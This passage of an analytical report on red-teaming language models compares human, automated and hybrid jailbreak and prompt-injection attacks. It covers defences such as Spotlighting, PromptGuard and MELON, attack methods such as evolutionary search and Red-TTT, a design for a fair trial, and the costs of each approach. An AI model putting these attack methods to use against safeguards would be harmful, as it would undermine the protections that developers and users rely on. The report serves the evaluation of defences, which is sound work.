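Manual solvers were often faster. The median solving time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight, although the abstract gives the ratio as 5.2. Mulla and colleagues warn that selection also affects this result. Someone who can solve a challenge in five minutes has no reason to write a script, so quick solutions are mostly manual.

Whether manual or automated solvers were faster also depends on the kind of average. On one challenge, the median manual solver took 3.9 minutes and the median automated solver took 25.8 minutes, but the mean was 321 hours for manual solvers and 0.6 hours for automated ones. Solve time included everything between a user's first attempt and the solution, even days away from the computer, so a few people who returned weeks later could greatly raise the mean.

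In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025), another Dreadnode team, had language models attack 70 Crucible challenges by writing and running their own code, with no person involved. They report that the models were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On one of these, human solvers took an average of 1,296.5 hours, or 54 days, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 8.9 minutes. The human figure almost certainly includes long breaks, and the model's time covers only its one successful run out of ten.

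Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the 12 models and solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once. Two challenges that a handful of people had solved were too hard for every model. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably solve more.

All seven researchers on the Crucible study worked for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in the results. The company sells a platform for automated red-teaming and later cited the study as evidence that automation beats manual work. The study itself is more cautious and recommends combining human creativity with automated execution. That recommendation is reasonable, but the hybrid success rate can't support it, so it rests on the researchers' interpretation of how people attacked.

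### People and search software against the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) provides a better comparison because people and software attacked the same defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

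The human attacks came from an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants used prompt injection against AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulated office with tools such as email and a calendar. An attack succeeded if the agent did something its user never asked for, such as emailing a stranger. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know whether a defence was running.

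The automated attack on these challenges was an evolutionary search, similar in principle to GPTFuzzer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of the best ones. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario (one combination of task, model and defence).

The table shows the five defences for which the paper gives detailed human results. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's instructions after the untrusted text. PromptGuard and Protect AI are filters that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to check whether it still takes the same actions.

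| Defence | Human submissions that worked (range across models) | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | 0.4% to 43.7% | 47% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0.2% to 12.0% | 69% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 1.0% to 23.8% | 75% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 0.0% to 32.5% | 81% | 90% |
| MELON | 0.0% to 2.4% | 71% | 89% |

The search's much higher success rates are not directly comparable with the human ones. The human column gives the share of individual submissions that worked, while the search columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. The human figures also cover one pair of tasks per defence, while the search figures cover a larger set.

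On five of six models, a larger share of human submissions worked with PromptGuard than without it. This is odd because PromptGuard can only block text, so it shouldn't make an attack easier. Perhaps different people attempted the two versions, or the same people reused prompts that had already worked. The scoring may also have contributed. Participants earned more points for shorter prompts, and the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep submitting trimmed copies of an attack that worked. The 265 successful human attacks on Spotlighting may therefore include many near-duplicates.

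For a fairer comparison, Nasr and colleagues used the 29 scenarios that both people and the search had attacked.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- |
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

In the 100% figure, a scenario counts as broken if any participant succeeded. This gives people a large advantage, because many of them attacked each scenario independently while the search had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect the search would also do much better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

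Comparing the search with one person is fairer, but only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two broke fewer. All three could also put more effort into some scenarios than others. These results suggest that the search was roughly as good as a committed entrant, and that a crowd could find weaknesses that one run of the search missed.

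People collectively needed fewer queries, but the paper gives no total for human attempts, so readers can't calculate how many queries people used for each break. The paper also claims that people beat every challenge, but its detailed results show a success rate of 0.0% on three defended challenges. Rounding could explain this, as could the stricter rule in those results, which also required the agent to finish its user's own task.

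As far as the paper describes, the search didn't start from the competition's winning prompts, so it doesn't test a hybrid in which software builds on the best human attacks. The researchers did help the search a little by editing the rewriting model's instructions, which included tips. Details of the defence also helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without them and 95% with them. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the search's attacks.

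The paper's jailbreak tests had no human competitors. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against the Circuit Breakers defence. Scale AI's experts had jailbroken the RR model, which uses the same defence, on about half of the requests. But the automated attacker was trained against the defended model in 32 sessions per request, with up to five attempts in each, and its score used probabilities from inside the model, while the experts had only black-box access.

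### How to run a fair three-way trial

Researchers would have to assign the methods themselves, instead of letting entrants choose, to find out what people and software each contribute. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medical trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. They point out that nobody would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, but red-teaming researchers make a similar mistake when they allow one method more attempts than another.

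The trial would need three groups:

| Group | How it attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | An expert writes every message in an ordinary chat window |
| Automated | A pipeline runs without anyone intervening |
| Mixed | An expert directs the same pipeline, gives it ideas and edits its prompts |

Comparing the mixed group with the automated group would show what the expert adds, and comparing it with the manual group would show what the software adds. The automated pipeline should contain no strategies written for the trial, or its results would already include part of the expert's contribution.

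Experts vary so much that each one should work by hand on some defences and with the pipeline on others, in a random order. This allows each expert's results to be compared across the two methods and prevents practice from favouring one of them. Every attempt should stay in its assigned group, even if an expert in the mixed group solves the task before starting the software. Moving that attempt to the manual group would bring back the selection effect that distorts the Crucible results.

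He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every attack the same number of calls to the target, with each reply counting as one call. They record calls to the attacker model separately, because some attacks need fewer target calls but use the attacker model more. The trial should also report success at several budgets. Against Llama 3.1 8B, for example, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

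The two groups with experts also need the same working time. A person typing by hand may run out of time long before using 800 calls, which is a valid result if the researchers report both the time limit and the call limit. They should compare one expert with one run of the software, and ten experts with ten runs, to avoid giving a crowd the advantage it had in Nasr and colleagues' comparison.

The target defences should be new to the experts, the pipeline's developers and the attacker model, so that none of them can reuse a known solution. Everyone should receive the same description of each defence, since having a description helped the search against MELON. The developers should also finalise the pipeline's settings before they see the targets. A pilot test could screen out targets so easy that the groups score alike, as J2 and human experts did against GPT-4o.

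Judges should see the harmful request and the target's reply, but not which group produced the attack. The attack's wording could reveal the group, so they should look at it only when the reply makes no sense without it. At least two people should judge each reply independently, with a third to settle disagreements. If an automated judge does the first sorting, the researchers should check its errors separately for each group, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Judges could then sort the successful attacks by tactic to show whether the mixed group found different weaknesses.

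To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, the trial would need about 350 independent attempts per group, and more if attempts by the same expert tend to succeed or fail together. With Scale AI's limit of half an hour per attempt, 350 attempts would take up to 175 hours of expert time in each of the two groups that include people.

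## What each approach costs

Even a fair trial between people and software would leave a developer with the question of which to pay for. To answer it, the developer needs the cost per verified success:

cost per verified success = (preparation + attacks + review) / successes confirmed by a person

Preparation is the time experts spend writing templates, tactics or strategies and getting the software to use them. Attacks include working time and every model call, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Review is the time people spend checking replies the automated judge has passed.

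Counting only successful runs can make an attack look much cheaper than it is. When Dawson and colleagues had language models attack Crucible challenges, successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, and failed runs between $0.096 and $133.35. *TRACE* (2026) accounts for failures by dividing the average spend per request by the success rate, but its formula omits preparation and review.

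*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a milder correction that lowers the score for each success according to the number of steps it took. At the paper's setting, a success on the last allowed step still scores 0.8 out of 1. If two attacks each succeed on half of the requests, one immediately and the other on the last allowed step, they would score 50% and 40%, even if the second took a hundred times as many steps.

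### The break-even rule

Suppose preparation costs *P*, and each success then costs *h* with the hybrid and *e* with an expert working by hand. For *n* successes, the hybrid is cheaper when *P* + *hn* < *en*, or

*n* > *P* / (*e* − *h*)

A hybrid therefore pays once the preparation cost divided by the saving per success is smaller than the number of successes needed.

In an illustrative example, an expert who earns $60 an hour succeeds on 70% of requests, taking 15 minutes for each success and 30 minutes for each failure. That averages 19.5 minutes per request, or 27.9 minutes and $27.86 per success. The hybrid needs 40 hours of the expert's time to prepare ($2,400), plus $2 of computing per request and $3 of review per success. At the same 70% success rate, each success costs $2 / 0.7 + $3 = $5.86 after preparation. That saves $22 per success, so the hybrid recovers the $2,400 by the 110th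 success.

The times are close to those of Scale AI's red-teamers, who averaged 13 to 17 minutes per success with a 30-minute limit. But the result depends on how the expert would otherwise work. If the expert used a tool that cut the time by 35%, as the word-suggestion tool did in 2022, the expert's cost would fall to $18.11 and the hybrid wouldn't break even until the 196th success.

### Lower success rates and unreliable judges

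If the expert's performance stays the same, a less successful hybrid takes longer to pay for itself.

| Hybrid's success rate | Cost per success | Breaks even at | Requests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $5.86 | 110th success | 158 |
| 35% | $8.71 | 126th success | 360 |
| 10% | $23.00 | 495th success | 4,950 |
| 5% | $43.00 | Never | – |

The last column matters most to a developer with a fixed test set. On 200 requests, the hybrid with a 35% success rate finds 70 jailbreaks, too few to recover its preparation cost. At success rates below about 8%, the hybrid costs more per success than the expert even if preparation is free.

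A harder target would probably slow the expert down too. If the expert's success rate fell to 35%, each success would cost $70.71. A hybrid with a 10% success rate would then break even at the 51st success.

False positives raise the cost of each verified success because reviewers spend time rejecting them and the computing cost is divided among fewer real successes. If the judge reports a 70% success rate but reviewers reject half of those successes, the true rate is 35%, each verified success costs $11.71, and the hybrid breaks even at the 149th.

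Judges do make mistakes on this scale. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. In a set of 330 replies with no outright refusals, only 64.7% of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were also successes according to the human labels. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures in that set as successes, and 5.8% in another. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same underlying language model, so they may perform differently as originally released.

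Even a 5% error rate is expensive when successes are rare. If ten replies in 1,000 are real successes, a judge that catches nine of them and wrongly passes 5% of the rest will send about 59 replies to reviewers. At $3 per reply, review costs nearly $20 per confirmed success.

### Published computing costs

Most papers report model calls or tokens (words or parts of words) instead of money. Zhou and colleagues report that AutoRedTeamer, the system that takes attacks from research papers, uses 16 model calls and 19,000 tokens per request against GPT-4o. At its 69% success rate, that is about 23 calls and 27,500 tokens per success. The system would need about 60,000 tokens per success without its record of which attacks had worked before, and about 190,000 if it selected attacks at random.

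Software can also require a lot of preparation. In the same test, AutoDAN-Turbo needed only about eight calls per success against GPT-4o, but it had already used 60,000 calls to build its library of strategies, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. By the break-even rule, AutoDAN-Turbo would use fewer total calls than AutoRedTeamer only after about 3,900 successes.

For each request, Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero makes about 21,000 calls to the attacker, the surrogates and the classifier before sending the target at most 30 prompts. That works out to about 21,000 calls per success against GPT-4o, where nearly every request succeeded, and about 91,000 against GPT-5 with low reasoning, where 23% succeeded. Most of these calls go to small models that cost little to run, so comparing the totals with AutoRedTeamer's 23 calls would make Jailbreak-Zero look more expensive than it is.

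Wen and colleagues counted the calls that are left out when only queries to the target model are reported. In their first stage, TAP averaged 39 calls per request to write and select attacks and six to judge replies, while JailbreakSkill averaged three and four, respectively.

A few papers report costs. Gautam and colleagues spent $115.85 on two AutoRISE runs that took about 15.4 hours in total. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the cost because three models scored every attempt. *AgenticRed* (2026), which describes a search for better attack system designs, estimates $500 to $1,000 for a five-day run, mostly for graphics processors. At $60 an hour, these sums would pay for about two to 17 hours of an expert's time.

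### Red-TTT

In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to get more from each attempt by training the attacker during the attack. (They are a different team from the one behind Jailbreak-Zero.) The attacker works on one harmful request at a time. In each round, it writes eight prompts, the target replies, and a scoring system grades the replies. The program then adjusts a small set of added weights to make prompts like the best ones more likely. After 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, it discards the added weights and starts over on the next request.

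Like AutoDAN's score, this one ranks failed prompts, but it does so by giving partial credit for replies that make some progress towards the goal. Since one success is enough, the updates increasingly favour the highest-scoring prompts over those that are just above average.

The researchers compared this with best-of-N, which here means sampling the same number of prompts from an attacker that doesn't change. They used three starting attackers: a model with a short instruction, the trained attacker from *Jailbreak-R1*, and ReNeLLM, which applies rewriting operations and scenarios written by people. The table shows averages over four target models, calculated as if every request used all 120 prompts.

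| Starting attacker | Success, best-of-N | Success, Red-TTT | Prompts per success, best-of-N | Prompts per success, Red-TTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short instruction | 38.1% | 57.3% | 315 | 210 |
| ReNeLLM | 68.3% | 80.9% | 176 | 148 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 61.4% | 79.0% | 196 | 152 |

The prompt count excludes the calls used to calculate the partial credit. The program sends each reply back to the target with a scoring form, which roughly doubles the calls to the target. With those calls included, Red-TTT with the short instruction needs about 419 target calls per success, more than best-of-N's 315, but it succeeds on some requests where best-of-N fails. In one test against Llama 3 8B, the unchanging attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts as Red-TTT to reach the same success rate.

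The number of prompts per success also depends heavily on the judge. Against gpt-oss-20b, Red-TTT with the short instruction succeeded on 47.5% of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, which also supplied part of the training score. When a separate model applied stricter criteria, the rate fell to 6.0%, which raises the number of prompts per success from 253 to 2,000. Red-TTT still beat best-of-N by 3.5 percentage points under the stricter judge.

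The best-of-N results also allow a rough estimate of how much money human material saves. With ReNeLLM's operations and scenarios, each success took 139 fewer prompts than with the short instruction. If each prompt, with its reply and judging, costs one cent, that saves $1.39 per success, and $2,400 of preparation would pay for itself only after more than 1,700 successes. Human material therefore takes much longer to pay for itself when the alternative is a cheap automated attacker than when it is an expert typing by hand. But the cost per success doesn't reflect that ReNeLLM also succeeded on many more requests within the same budget. Its prompts may also cost more to write, since each can be rewritten up to six times.

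### Pay and bounties

Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, an advertisement for contract work, offers $70 to $84 an hour. Institute Data's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026) reposts another Mercor advertisement, for $50 to $111 an hour. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour across all its experts, most of whom do other work. These rates don't include whatever Mercor charges its clients.

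The hourly rate has little effect on the break-even point, because higher pay raises the cost of both preparation and manual attacks. If review takes three minutes of the same expert's time, raising pay from $50 to $111 an hour moves the break-even point only from the 113th success to the 103rd.

Bounties are harder to convert into a cost per success. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which at $60 an hour would buy 750 hours of work. But a universal jailbreak works on many requests, so it is worth much more than a single success. The company also pays only for results, so unsuccessful hackers are not paid for their time. Hackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on its prototype filters without finding a universal jailbreak, and at $60 an hour that time was worth about $283,000.

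*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried and the number of attempts needed to test each one. At two cents an attempt, testing 200 candidates 50 times each would cost $200. The formula excludes the labour of inventing the candidates.

### Preparation that papers leave out

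Several other cost figures leave out human preparation. AutoRedTeamer starts with four attacks based on human work, including templates by the jailbreaker Pliny, but Zhou and colleagues count only the model calls used to add more attacks. Without those four, its success rate against Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 78%. AutoRISE's runs need no human annotation, as Gautam and colleagues state, but people supplied the starting techniques and ideas. The *Red-TTT* paper counts prompts but doesn't give the cost of ReNeLLM's human-written material or of its own computing.

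A cost estimate can reasonably leave out preparation when the material is already public and the reader only wants to reuse it. Leaving it out is misleading for a developer who plans to commission private strategies, which cost money and may be the only ones the target model hasn't been trained to refuse. Jailbreak-Zero needs the least preparation because its attacker works from a short instruction.

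### Requests that only an expert can break

The average cost per success does not predict the cost of the next one. Suppose the hybrid in the worked example attacks 100 requests and succeeds on 70, at $5.86 each, not counting preparation. An expert then tries the other 30, succeeding on ten in 15 minutes each and spending half an hour on each failure. Including the time spent on failures, those ten successes cost $75 each. The average over all 80 successes is $14.50, but neither the hybrid nor the expert could produce another success at that price.

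The expert may be worth $75, even compared with $5.86, because the hybrid had already failed on those ten requests, and they could include the most dangerous ones in the set. A better report would show how many requests each approach had broken at each level of spending, and which requests only one approach could break. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does something similar by measuring how long an attacker takes to get a first jailbreak, with limits on the number of strategies and turns.

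When one automated attack fails on a request, another may succeed without human help. Red-TTT succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the requests where best-of-N had failed with all 120 prompts, depending on the attacker and target. It makes sense to try a different kind of automated attack before paying for expert time.

Averages across people can mislead too. Nasr and colleagues point out that most attacks in an open competition may come from beginners or people who submit repeatedly. The average entrant's cost per success is therefore a poor guide to an expert's.

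### Renewing the material

Preparing an attacker is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs before the target changes too much. In Jailbreak-Zero, two rounds of safety training on the target raised the cost of each success by about 54% for the untrained attacker and about 23% for the attacker retrained after each round, not counting the cost of retraining.

Stored prompts can become less useful sooner than the method that produced them. Red-TTT's prompts for Llama 3 8B worked on about 77% of requests against that model, but on only 29.0% against GPT-4.1 mini and 7.5% against gpt-oss-20b. Running the method again on a new target takes more work than resending old prompts, but it lets the attacker adapt to that target.

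Gautam and colleagues put the cost of testing a further model at $1 to $3, so a developer can check whether old material still works after every change to the model or its filters, and pay for new material only when it is worthwhile. Suppose a new release halves the example hybrid's success rate to 35%. The hybrid would then find 70 jailbreaks on 200 requests, for $610. If ten hours of expert work ($600) restored the old rate, it would find 140 for $1,420. The extra 70 would cost $11.57 each, compared with $27.86 each if an expert found them by hand.

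The material can go out of date quickly, though how quickly will vary by developer. Anthropic's comparison of automated attacks with its bounties covered three generations of filters between April and September 2026, roughly one every two months. A hybrid that had to start over with each generation would need to get its 110 successes in about two months.
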